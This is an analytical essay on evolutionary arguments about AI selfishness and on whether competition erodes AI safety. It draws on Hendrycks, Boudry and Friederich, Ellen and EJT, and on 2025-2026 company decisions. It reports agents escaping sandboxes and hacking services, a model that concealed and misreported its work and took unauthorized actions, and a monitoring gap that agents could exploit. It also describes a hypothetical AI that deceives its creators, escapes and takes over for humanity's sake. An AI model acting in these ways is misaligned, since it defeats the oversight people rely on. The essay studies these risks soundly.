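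The objection about borrowing between AI lineages is weaker than it looks. Bacteria routinely exchange genes across lineages, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, and they evolve very well. If a harmful feature helps one company's AI sell, borrowing lets rivals adopt it sooner. Borrowing makes it harder to tell which lineage is winning, but the feature can still spread.

Boudry and Friederich mainly object that intelligent people direct AI development. Engineers partly understand their systems, so the variations they try are not random. More importantly, people decide which systems to keep. Even if variation were random, they argue, the selectors' intelligence would decisively affect which traits are favored. The Lewontin conditions do not distinguish intelligent selection from blind selection, because they require only that some variants reproduce more than others, for whatever reason.

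They compare AI development to domestication. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it regains that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated by this definition, because people developed both GPT-4 and GPT-5 and decided when to release them. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing in the wild.

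Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, because dogs vary, they inherit their temperament, and some have many more descendants than others. Yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from reproducing. Other breeders have wanted fighting dogs and produced those. Boudry and Friederich therefore caution that domesticated AIs are not necessarily safe, since an army could breed very lethal AIs while fully controlling their reproduction. But they deny that selection by people will, by default, produce AIs that seek dominance for themselves.

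Some critics accuse Hendrycks of changing what he means by "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses a minimal definition, which includes breeding, to show that natural selection applies to AIs. But he bases his prediction that AIs will be selfish on examples from nature, such as cuckoos and lions, which evolved without anyone choosing which of them would reproduce.

Hendrycks anticipated some of this criticism in his appendix, where he explains that he does not separate artificial from natural selection because people's choices are so often constrained. The people nominally in charge have to stay competitive, so what they select depends mostly on competition, not on what would be safest. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development is natural selection. He also cites Godfrey-Smith, whose framework his critics use, for the view that artificial selection has no theoretical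 importance within biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether the Lewontin conditions hold, but they insist that it greatly affects which traits evolve.

The critics are right that showing AIs undergo selection does not show they will behave like wild animals, since that depends on who or what does the selecting. But the charge of shifting definitions is somewhat unfair, because Hendrycks separately argues that competition leaves the selectors little choice. A hobbyist who likes gentle dogs can keep breeding them even if a neighbor breeds vicious ones, but a company may not be able to keep making careful AIs if its customers leave for a rival. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much freedom AI developers have, which evolutionary theory cannot settle.

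### What breeders cannot see

Breeders can also fail because they overlook a trait. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that man can act "only on external and visible characters". They consider an AI that understands what its developers are selecting for and hides its selfishness to get selected. They answer that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so selection could not have made it selfish. For the process to be Darwinian, selfishness would have to grow a little in each of many generations without developers ever responding effectively, and they know of no compelling reason to expect this.

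This is a good answer to the claim that selection would create a scheming AI from nothing, but a trait can escape notice without any scheming. In the earlier example, developers might be able to recognize only five of the 10 evasive systems. Users still copy each evasive system 1.2 times. Developers now fix 30 percent of the recognizable copies, which is initially 15 percent of all evasive copies, as before. In the first generation, the evasive share stays at 10 percent. After ten generations it is about 24 percent, and almost all the evasive systems are of the kind that developers cannot recognize, because the corrections have removed most of the others.

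The example assumes that developers never learn to recognize the hidden kind, which is pessimistic. It also assumes that some hidden systems are already in the population at the start. But the result does not require any system to have intentions, and it can occur even if developers work hard throughout. This sort of selection seems more plausible than systems gradually developing a desire for power, and a reassuring comparison with dogs does not rule it out.

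The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made the same point in *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They warn that AI systems capable of genuine Darwinian evolution may soon emerge from current trends. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, they also warn that any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will select for traits that help AIs escape.

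Boudry responded in Quillette with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), restating the argument he had made with Friederich. He writes that evolving by some form of selection does not in itself make AIs selfish or dangerous, because that depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. He welcomes the distinction between breeders and ecosystems as similar to his own, but thinks an ecosystem scenario is further away than the three researchers suggest.

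Boudry continued the argument in a commentary for PNAS and then on his blog. The three researchers had replied that people will increasingly have to judge AIs by their outward behavior, because nobody will understand how they work inside. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but he points out that breeders chose dogs by how they looked and behaved for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. The precedent only partly supports him, because breeders lived with their dogs for years and saw them in most of the situations that mattered, whereas developers test an AI briefly before people give it tasks that nobody foresaw.

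Boudry also cites the technologist Eric Drexler, who argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on "whole systems facing survival pressures". This is a reasonable description of what happens inside a laboratory, but the commercial competition that Hendrycks describes takes place outside it, where customers choose between whole products.

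A reader of Boudry's post replied with an incident from 2026, in which agents running OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reader took this as proof that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed. The incident shows that developers can lose control of what their agents do, but not that the agents are evolving. Evolution would require them to produce varied successors over many generations, with the more evasive ones leaving more copies. The incident mostly weakens Boudry's claim that AIs are still under complete control. He says he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

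Boudry and Friederich have always agreed with Hendrycks that feral AIs would be dangerous. They expect that superintelligent AIs would seek dominance and resist shutdown if they reproduced without supervision and competed for resources over many generations. But they think even AIs beyond human control might not develop these tendencies, because very intelligent systems could plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection.

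The philosophers Boudry and Friederich had spent years trying to persuade each other, with Friederich much more worried about AI. By Boudry's account, writing the paper made Friederich less worried about evolution producing selfish AIs, though not about other disasters, while Boudry came to take evolutionary scenarios more seriously.

### Ellen's claim that evolution reaches further

Remmelt Ellen, in *Deconfusing AI and evolution*, criticizes Hendrycks from the opposite side. Ellen is a LessWrong writer mentored by Forrest Landry, who originated the argument that long-term AGI safety is impossible. He finds Hendrycks's claims "roughly right" but thinks they miss dynamics that people would also have to control. Hendrycks describes a population of separate agents, but Ellen argues that evolution would occur even inside a single AI with no rivals.

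Ellen's argument is about fully autonomous AI, which can keep itself in existence without humans. Its hardware wears out, so it has to keep making new parts. Ellen uses "code" for any stable arrangement stored in this hardware, including software and physical differences between chips. Some variants of the code will be better than others at getting their hardware maintained and replaced, and these will become more common. The system is therefore a population of parts, even though it looks like one machine. In the long run, Ellen argues, this population will drift toward whatever keeps the hardware going, including conditions in which humans cannot live.

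Ellen disagrees with much of Yudkowsky's claim that evolution is slow and stupid. Yudkowsky's calculations assume random mutations that pass from parent to offspring and give a fixed advantage. Ellen answers that an advantage can change with circumstances. For example, the gene variant behind sickle cell disease helps people where malaria is common and is harmful elsewhere. Ellen also argues that an AI rewrites its own code as it learns and can send useful code across existing hardware in moments. Selection would then act on intelligent changes, which should make evolution much faster.

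Boudry and Friederich start from the same fact as Ellen, that intelligence directs the changes, but reach the opposite conclusion, that this makes the process less Darwinian. They differ partly because Boudry and Friederich imagine an outside breeder who can reject a clever change to the AI, while Ellen imagines an AI with nobody outside it and doubts that any part of it could do the breeder's job.

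Ellen argues that a controller built to stop the drift would have to model all the effects of a changing system on a complicated world, and would not have the capacity. The controller would also have to be, or become part of, a fully autonomous AI, so it would need its own controller, and so on without end. If Ellen is right, two of Hendrycks's remedies, the artificial conscience and the Leviathan, could not work permanently, because both rely on AI to restrain AI.

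One of several LessWrong users who questioned Ellen's argument asked what it means for a single entity to evolve, since selection seems to require a population in which some members lose out. The same user didn't see why a superintelligence that faced no threat would change its priorities. Ellen answered that the competing population consists of the system's own parts. This reply is coherent, but it makes the argument depend on how much freedom the parts have. The cells of a body also vary and multiply, and the body keeps most of them in check for decades, though it sometimes fails, as in cancer.

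Another reader suggested that an AI could store its goals in many identical copies and repair any copy that changed, so the controller would never drift. Ellen agreed that a flipped bit is easy to repair by comparing it with reference code, but asked what would count as an error in a neural network, whose behavior in a new situation nobody can fully predict from its weights.

This is a fair difficulty, but it is separate from natural selection. If the AI preserves its goals exactly, those goals do not vary and selection cannot act on them, just as it could not act on Yudkowsky's encrypted machines. The goals may still lead to terrible behavior in circumstances the designers did not anticipate, but that would be a failure of the original design and a danger even if nothing evolved.

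Ellen also claims that to deny evolution would occur, one must assume that none of quadrillions of variants ever has any advantage. This is true if "evolution" means only that some selection takes place somewhere, but not if it means that the system changes in a harmful direction. In the example with 100 AI systems, evasive ones had a 20 percent advantage in every generation, yet their share did not rise. Ellen needs to show that correction would be too weak, and the number of variants alone is not enough to show this.

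One commenter, who considered the post the clearest statement of Ellen's position, granted that a very large system, given long enough, might end up with AIs that exist only to propagate themselves. But the commenter argued that one could equally say the second law of thermodynamics makes human extinction inevitable. They expected selection to be so weak, and superintelligent AIs to be so good at minimizing errors, that the effect might not be measurable before the sun explodes.

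Ellen says human extinction is at most hundreds of years away. He supports this with a trend in energy use which, if it continued, would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. The trend concerns the growth of technology in general and does not show how fast selection would change an AI. When the commenter asked about speed, Ellen replied that calculating rates was "above my paygrade" and deserved a separate post.

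## Whether competition overpowers safety measures

Boudry and Friederich's comparison with dog breeding is reassuring only if AI developers are free to choose the traits they want. Hendrycks thinks competition removes most of that freedom. He grants that companies have some economic reasons to make their models safer but says the desire for performance outweighs them. His evidence is the history of AI up to 2023, and several companies have since made decisions that test his claim more directly.

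### From Deep Blue to deep learning

Hendrycks begins with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It searched about 200 million moves a second and followed explicit rules that people could read. Such programs, known as symbolic AI, were also modular, with separate components for separate jobs. Mathematical theory guaranteed some of their results.

In the 2010s, the leading systems moved to deep learning, in which a neural network learns from examples or practice instead of following rules written by people. AlphaZero started with only the basic rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Within two hours it was beating typical human players, and soon afterward it could easily have beaten Deep Blue. It could also learn Go, which Deep Blue could not. But nobody could find the reasons for its moves by reading its code.

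Hendrycks also points to language models, which acquire skills that nobody designed, such as arithmetic and coding. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to explain how to build a bomb, although its developers had tried to make it refuse. By his account, developers first wrote rules, then chose by hand which features of the data a system should use, then let systems learn the features, and finally let them learn without human supervision, with less oversight at each step. Researchers who once talked about "designing" AIs now talk about "steering" them, and he says they gave up control voluntarily because they were competing to build the most impressive models.

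This history shows that the most successful systems became harder to inspect. It is much weaker evidence that competition eroded safety, because developers did not have a transparent system that could do the same work. A company with no rivals would still have had good reason to switch to deep learning. To blame competition, we would need cases in which a developer could have kept a safety property with only a moderate sacrifice but gave it up because a rival had done so. Hendrycks's history contains no clear case of this. Deep Blue was also harmless mainly because it could only play chess, and its transparency had little to do with its safety.

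Hendrycks could reply that selection, as he defines it, doesn't require anyone to give up safety reluctantly. Developers copied the systems that performed best, and those systems happened to be opaque. That reply is fair, and opacity is a good example of an unwanted trait that spreads along with a wanted one. But the example doesn't show what happens when developers know a trait is dangerous and work hard to keep it out.

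Things have since improved on one of Hendrycks's own examples. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a voluntary policy that requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. One of its standards requires protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do things it was trained to refuse. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) writes that the company became more resistant to jailbreaks than it would have been without something like the policy. He is not a neutral judge, since he works at Anthropic and led the rewrite of the policy that took effect in February 2026, and he is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort. The strongest protections also cover only a few uses, chiefly chemical and biological weapons. But Anthropic (2026) reports that it put the whole standard in place in May 2025 at reasonable cost, and that some other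 companies have installed similar filters. We would not expect companies to add a measure like this in the middle of a race if competition always eroded safety.

### Whether training matters more than the market

Some skeptics of evolutionary arguments think market incentives are a fairly weak guide to what AIs will be like, compared with developers' training decisions. Two companies that sell to the same customers can train on different data, reward different behavior and end up with models that differ a lot in honesty. And unlike a dog breeder, who has to wait for the next litter, a company can change a model directly when it finds a fault.

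One reply is that companies make these training decisions under competition too. For example, OpenAI built GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, to handle long tasks with little human help. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model was less prone to "laziness", or easing off when a task gets difficult, but it sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission. OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorized behavior. Customers want an agent that finishes the job, which gave OpenAI a reason to train for persistence, and a tendency to overstep seems to have come with it.

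In this example the harmful trait came from training, as the skeptics would expect, without customers having to choose an overreaching agent over a careful one. But commercial demand influenced what the company trained for. The skeptics' point is strongest for traits that don't affect sales, since a company can then train for whatever it thinks best. Several of the traits that worry Hendrycks do affect sales, including the ability to gather resources and work without supervision. For these traits, knowing about the market helps predict what developers will aim for, though not how well they will control the side effects.

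### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The best evidence for Hendrycks's premise comes from Anthropic, a company that takes safety seriously. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026.

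In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns, suggesting that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement.

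This is very close to Hendrycks's own reason for thinking that one careful developer cannot solve the problem.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models. Roughly, these are models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
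- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will hold back until it is at least as careful as they are.

A July 2026 version of the policy still lists the appendix that contains these promises. However, Anthropic no longer promises to wait in the situation that Hendrycks fears most, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless.

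However, Anthropic says that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It removed the pledge because it expected careful developers to lose out, not because any had. The decision therefore shows that the company's leaders believe something like Hendrycks's premise, which is weaker evidence than a case of the premise coming true. A company that just wanted to grow faster would also have had reason to blame its competitors, and outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart.

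Anthropic gives other reasons as well. It had hoped that capability thresholds would produce agreement about when AI had become dangerous, but its tests were inconclusive. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also become more interested in economic growth and in staying ahead in AI than in safety. Finally, one company may be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed for later models. Anthropic cites a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which says that protecting a model from the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

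These reasons depend on competition more than they appear to. A company with no rivals could respond to an ambiguous test by waiting for a better one. Karnofsky writes that the only plausible way to protect models against state attackers in time would be to pause development, perhaps for years, or to put so much effort into security that the effect was similar. He might favor this if the rest of the industry would do the same, but he doesn't think it would. He says some companies not far behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity.

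Karnofsky nevertheless says the revision mainly corrects design flaws. In his view, the policy was never meant to cause a unilateral pause. Anthropic had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, though he accepts that the company gave people a different impression. He doubts that any leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this.

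Longtime safety writers disagreed mainly about whether the pledge had ever meant anything. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz says Anthropic abandoned many commitments and asks how far it broke its promises. Yudkowsky, quoted in a comment on the post, said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the slightest faith in the policy. The commenter asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty beforehand. Neither writer was discussing Hendrycks's paper, but if Yudkowsky is right, the episode is weaker evidence for the paper's premise than it first appears, because competition would only have removed a promise that Anthropic was never going to keep.

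Karnofsky also describes how competition can weaken safety even when a company's rules stay strict, by putting pressure on the people who decide whether the rules apply. Hendrycks's stories are instead about companies that loosen the rules on their AIs because rivals have done so. Under Anthropic's old policy, the company would have had to slow down or stop if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he expects its risk assessments to be more honest now that an alarming result no longer triggers a pause.

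Anthropic also narrowed its security requirements on 14 May 2025, so that they no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, and it activated the safeguards that included those requirements the same month. It said the dangers in question were more likely to come from large numbers of users getting around a model's restrictions than from an employee stealing the model. That may well be correct, and the company did not mention competitors. But Karnofsky writes that protecting the models from technically skilled employees with authorized access would have been unrealistic in the time available, so the schedule was also a factor.

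### The pauses of 2026

Within months of Anthropic's decision, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training anyway. Axios had already reported on 7 August, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6 Astra. This may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. OpenAI voluntarily told the US government that it planned to delay the release.

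Later that month, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. It said its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the risks. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The pause followed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had also hacked four other services, and that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and product work during the pause.

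Anthropic then revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In February Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, but by the end of August it had paused anyway. A company's published commitments are evidently a poor guide to what it will do, whether it has made a pledge or dropped one.

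OpenAI stopped again after an agent that was supposed to be working offline during training found a way around the restrictions and reached a public chatbot on 20 September. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI ended the training run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluation and the use of tools for its most powerful models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) explains that the company had moved training and testing into offline environments and used its strongest models to look for ways out of them.

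Hendrycks's premise allows for pauses like these but would not lead us to expect them. OpenAI and Anthropic were direct competitors, yet each chose to accept some delay to improve its safeguards.

The pauses were fairly short, though, and each began after something had gone wrong. Small delays matter more if they keep happening. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for two weeks twice a year. If the rival never pauses and both otherwise advance at the same speed, the company's lead shrinks by about a month a year and is gone after three years. A company that starts level with its rival is behind after the first pause. Pausing hurts a company's position much less if its rivals also pause, as happened to some extent in the summer of 2026. That summer therefore shows that leading companies can withstand delays of a few weeks, but not that they would accept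 a delay of a year, which is closer to what Karnofsky thinks the strictest security would require.

It is also hard to know whether the pauses were long enough. Earlier in 2026, the AI safety research organizations METR and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. If competition led a company to resume training slightly too early, outsiders might not find out until the next incident.

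OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence against the premise. The company shelved the release in late September, shortly before its developer conference, although the model had improved in some respects. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users about its work. In Hendrycks's story about loosened rules, an agent with these faults should have an advantage. Instead, OpenAI noticed the faults and withheld the model, much as a breeder would.

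But OpenAI had commercial reasons to do this. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, and the company already had GPT-6 Astra to sell. The case therefore shows that a developer will reject a dangerous trait that it can see and that would also harm its customers. It is less informative about traits that help the customer at someone else's expense, as when the AI in Hendrycks's TIME essay exploits security flaws in a competitor's systems.

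The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorized attacks on software supply chains. The attacks were simulated, and the institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards. But the comparison suggests that a dangerous tendency can grow from one released model to the next even while the company visibly spends time and money on safety.

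### What customers select for

Customers also influence AI development directly. Cowen expected this to make AIs more pleasant, since people copy the ones that please them, but what pleases people is not always good for them. Hendrycks explains how training can reward flattery. People who rate a model's answers reward it for saying what they believe is true, even when they are wrong, so it can earn higher ratings by agreeing with them than by correcting them.

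OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users had done some of the selecting, because OpenAI had used their ratings in training, and they had selected for approval and agreement. OpenAI overruled them within days by withdrawing the update because of the flattery.

In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and users who had become attached to the older model protested until the company restored it for paying customers. Two years earlier, Hendrycks and his coauthors had imagined protests like these. Users were selecting for familiarity and warmth, and their attachment kept the model in use after OpenAI had tried to retire it, without the model having to plan or want this. But OpenAI could still have refused, so the episode shows that users can pressure a developer but doesn't show that they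 can overpower one.

Business customers also put pressure on safety measures. Anthropic's filters sometimes block harmless requests, and some customers ask for exemptions. Karnofsky lists handling these complaints and requests among the many tasks needed to resist jailbreaks. Every exemption makes the product more convenient but slightly weakens the protection, so customers are in effect selecting for fewer refusals. Anthropic had published a report explaining why its safeguards met its standard, and Karnofsky says employees often point out that they would have to justify any change to the safeguards in the report's next update. He thinks this discourages changes that increase risk but doesn't rule them out. It is a modest institutional remedy of the general kind Hendrycks recommends, although a single company can abandon it at any time.

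Company decisions like these are hard to interpret because several pressures act at once and companies choose what to disclose. A controlled experiment could separate some of these pressures. Researchers could give the same task to a population of language model agents that differ in how strictly they follow rules, let simulated customers choose among them, and copy the most popular agents into the next round. They could vary how much the customers see and how often a developer corrects the agents. If rule-breaking spread even when customers saw most of it and corrections were frequent, that would support Hendrycks's argument. If it spread only when customers saw very little, better monitoring might be enough. But the researchers would decide how often the developer corrects the agents, and Hendrycks's premise is largely about whether competition lets real companies keep making corrections.

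## Whether selection makes AIs selfish toward humans

Even if competition leaves developers little freedom, it endangers people only if the AIs that spread treat people badly. Natural selection can also favor organisms that help others. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for members of their group that failed to feed that night. Worker ants serve a queen all their lives and never breed, and in some chains of bacteria about one cell in ten kills itself to supply the others with nitrogen. Hendrycks gives these examples himself, but argues that several of the mechanisms behind such cooperation would not lead AIs to cooperate with humans.

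### Why cooperation might leave humans out

One mechanism is reciprocity. An individual can gain by helping someone who will return the favor, or by earning a reputation that brings help from others. This works even among selfish individuals, and they can do it by habit or instinct instead of calculation. But the benefit has to outweigh the effort of helping. Hendrycks thinks it might for an AI that is about as capable as a person. A far more capable AI would gain little from working with us, just as we rarely cooperate with ravens, though AIs could still trade favors with each other.

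Economists might object that a very productive party can still gain from trading with a much less productive one, as a surgeon who types fast still gains by hiring a typist. That is true only while the typist's work is worth more than it costs to keep the typist alive. But if people still own the power stations and write the laws, AIs may have reason to cooperate with them long after human labor has lost its value.

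Kin selection favors helping relatives because they are likely to carry the same genes. Biologists summarize this in Hamilton's rule, which says that a gene for helping can spread if rb > c, where r is how closely the two individuals are related, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. Full siblings have an r of one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Hendrycks reverses the inequality, writing that the ratio of cost to benefit must be greater than relatedness. This does not affect his conclusion, because if r is close to zero, kin selection will not favor any help that has a cost to the helper. He remarks that we are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we would not like AIs to treat us as we treat cows.

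Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which could matter because Hendrycks defines selfishness by the spread of information, not only of genes. But when an AI helps a person, that does not produce more AIs like it unless the person then copies it.

Group selection can favor altruism when groups of cooperators do better than groups of selfish individuals. Hendrycks replies that a group of AIs would do even better without humans, unless the humans contributed something. He also points out that the same process makes groups hostile to each other. Chimpanzees, for example, are often generous within their own troop but merciless toward other troops.

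The remaining hope is that smarter AIs will also be more moral. Hendrycks says this requires that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans when AIs apply them, and that AIs that know them will act on them. If each of these three claims independently has an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 51 percent. Even fairly attractive moral theories might not help. An AI that followed Kant might refuse to lie to people or kill them but take no interest in whether their lives went well. John Rawls asked people to design a society without knowing what position they would have in it, but people who try this rarely consider that they might be cows, and AIs might leave out humans in the same way.

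### Caring about humans as a way to get copied

When Hendrycks discusses biological altruism, he mainly asks why selection would favor AIs that sacrifice their own fitness for humans. EJT, the commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether they would have to sacrifice anything. EJT is the philosopher Elliott Thornley. His forum profile links to Thornley's website, and a later version shows the name Thornley beside the initials. He made this detailed early objection around the time he was a philosophy fellow at the Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks's own organization.

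EJT distinguishes evolutionary altruism, which is behavior that raises another's fitness at a cost to one's own, from functional altruism, which is behavior motivated by concern for another's welfare for its own sake. Parents often look after a child out of love, which is functionally altruistic but evolutionarily selfish, because it does not reduce their fitness. A babysitter who works long hours purely for money, and has fewer children as a result, is functionally selfish but evolutionarily altruistic.

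One of Hendrycks's own examples of successful selfishness is an animal that steals food in a harsh winter to feed its young. The theft harms the animal's neighbors but benefits its young. If people could get AIs to treat them the way the animal treats its young, "selfish" AIs might be very good for them.

EJT thinks Hendrycks argues that natural selection favors evolutionarily selfish AIs, and that these AIs will probably be functionally selfish too, so selection favors AIs that do not care about human welfare. This seems a fair reading. Hendrycks's definition of selfishness requires no selfish intent, but he says in his introduction that selfish AIs will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans", a claim about motives that does not follow from the definition.

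EJT questions whether selection for fitness would give AIs selfish motives, and suggests that people are more likely to keep and copy AIs that seem to care about human welfare for its own sake, and more likely to shut off those that don't. Caring would then increase an AI's fitness, much as gentleness has helped many dogs, which Boudry and Friederich discuss in their comparison with domestication.

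The word "seem" is the weak point, because people can select only for signs of concern. The users who protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o were attached to the model's warmth, whether or not it cared about them. Customers also mostly want an AI to care about them, not about humanity. An AI sincerely devoted to its owner might still treat everyone else badly, as in Hendrycks's story of an assistant that breaks into a competitor's systems.

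EJT anticipates the objection about pretense and gives two replies. One is that pretending to care does not make an AI fitter than really caring, so selection gives no reason to expect pretenders to predominate. This is a good reply to the claim that selection favors indifference, but it is not very reassuring. If sincere and insincere AIs spread equally well, selection does not change their proportions, which then depend on which kind developers produced in the first place.

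His other reply is that an AI must be patient, aware of its situation and capable of deception before it can pretend for long. Developers might be able to eliminate functionally selfish AIs before they develop these traits. But developers may have little time, since GPT-6.1 Astra already sometimes misreported its own work. OpenAI withheld that model, so developers can still select against some deception after it appears.

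Hendrycks could also say that a selfish AI has more options. EJT compares such an AI to the philosopher David Hume's "sensible knave", who is generally honest but cheats whenever it is safe and profitable. An altruist that must always be honest would lose to the knave. EJT thinks this point has some merit but answers that an AI can care about people and still break rules. If an altruistic AI knew that a selfish AI was about to escape and take over the world, it might deceive its creators, escape first and take over instead, because that would be best for humans.

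EJT's example shows that altruists can compete, but it gives people little comfort. Humanity still loses control of its future, as Hendrycks fears, though to a kinder AI. If altruistic AIs also lied, developers who caught an AI lying could no longer conclude that it did not care about them, and an AI that did not care could claim to have lied for their sake.

### Altruists that compete first and help later

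An AI that uses all its resources to copy itself should outgrow one that uses some of them for human welfare. EJT answers that an altruistic AI could foresee this, put everything into copying itself at first, and begin helping people once competition eased. He compares the situation to one that Carl Shulman, a longtime AI risk researcher, described in a blog post about colonizing space.

Shulman imagines two civilizations that start to spread through an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Locusts care only about expanding as quickly as possible. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead happy, interesting lives. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they can expand at close to full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies available and only then turn to making people happy.

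In the meantime, the Eudaimonians' probes need only carry an instruction to do this later. Shulman suggests that the instruction might add a billionth to the information on board. Because a probe also needs engines, fuel and machinery, that might slow it by only a trillionth. While the Locusts traveled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind. That handicap would be decisive if the race were endless, but the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach, so the race ends long before the handicap matters. Computers can also compare copies of the instruction and correct errors, so it is much better protected than a gene in DNA.

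Robin Hanson agreed in the comments that the strategy could work for a civilization that controlled much of the frontier at the start, but he said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

The strategy would be harder to carry out on Earth. Shulman's civilizations expand through empty space, where nobody depends on the resources they use. On Earth, people need land, food and energy that a fast-growing population of AIs could use for itself, so an altruistic AI that plans to help people later must leave them enough to survive on from the beginning. If that made its population grow even 1 percent more slowly in each generation, an indifferent rival that started at the same size would be twice as numerous after 70 generations. If the difference were a trillionth,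 this would take about 700 billion generations.

Hendrycks expects that AIs able to edit their own values would come to value fitness above everything else, because any AI that valued something else would lose ground. This prediction, which he calls fitness convergence, seems to rule out patient altruists. However, an altruist waiting for the competition to end would behave almost exactly like an AI that valued only fitness, and would lose almost nothing by keeping its other values for later. Fitness convergence is therefore a better prediction of how AIs would behave during a race than of what they would value. If the race never ended, though, the altruist would never help anyone. In Shulman's example, physics ends the race, but on Earth an agreement or a winner would have to end it.

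### Groups that can check each other's code

EJT also doubts that selection must favor evolutionarily selfish AIs, and thinks Hendrycks may underrate group selection. In an invented example of group selection, two groups contain 100 AIs each, with 80 altruists in one and 20 in the other. Every AI leaves one copy of itself, plus extra copies equal to the share of altruists in its group. Helping reduces each altruist's total by 0.1.

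| | Copies left by each altruist | Copies left by each egoist | Altruists' share before | Altruists' share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly altruistic group | 1.7 | 1.8 | 80% | 79% |
| Mostly egoistic group | 1.1 | 1.2 | 20% | 19% |
| Both groups together | | | 50% | 54% |

Egoists do better than altruists in both groups, yet altruists become more common overall because the group that contains most of them grows faster. This cannot last long if the groups stay as they are, because egoists become a larger share of each one. For altruists to keep increasing, they have to keep finding each other and keeping egoists out.

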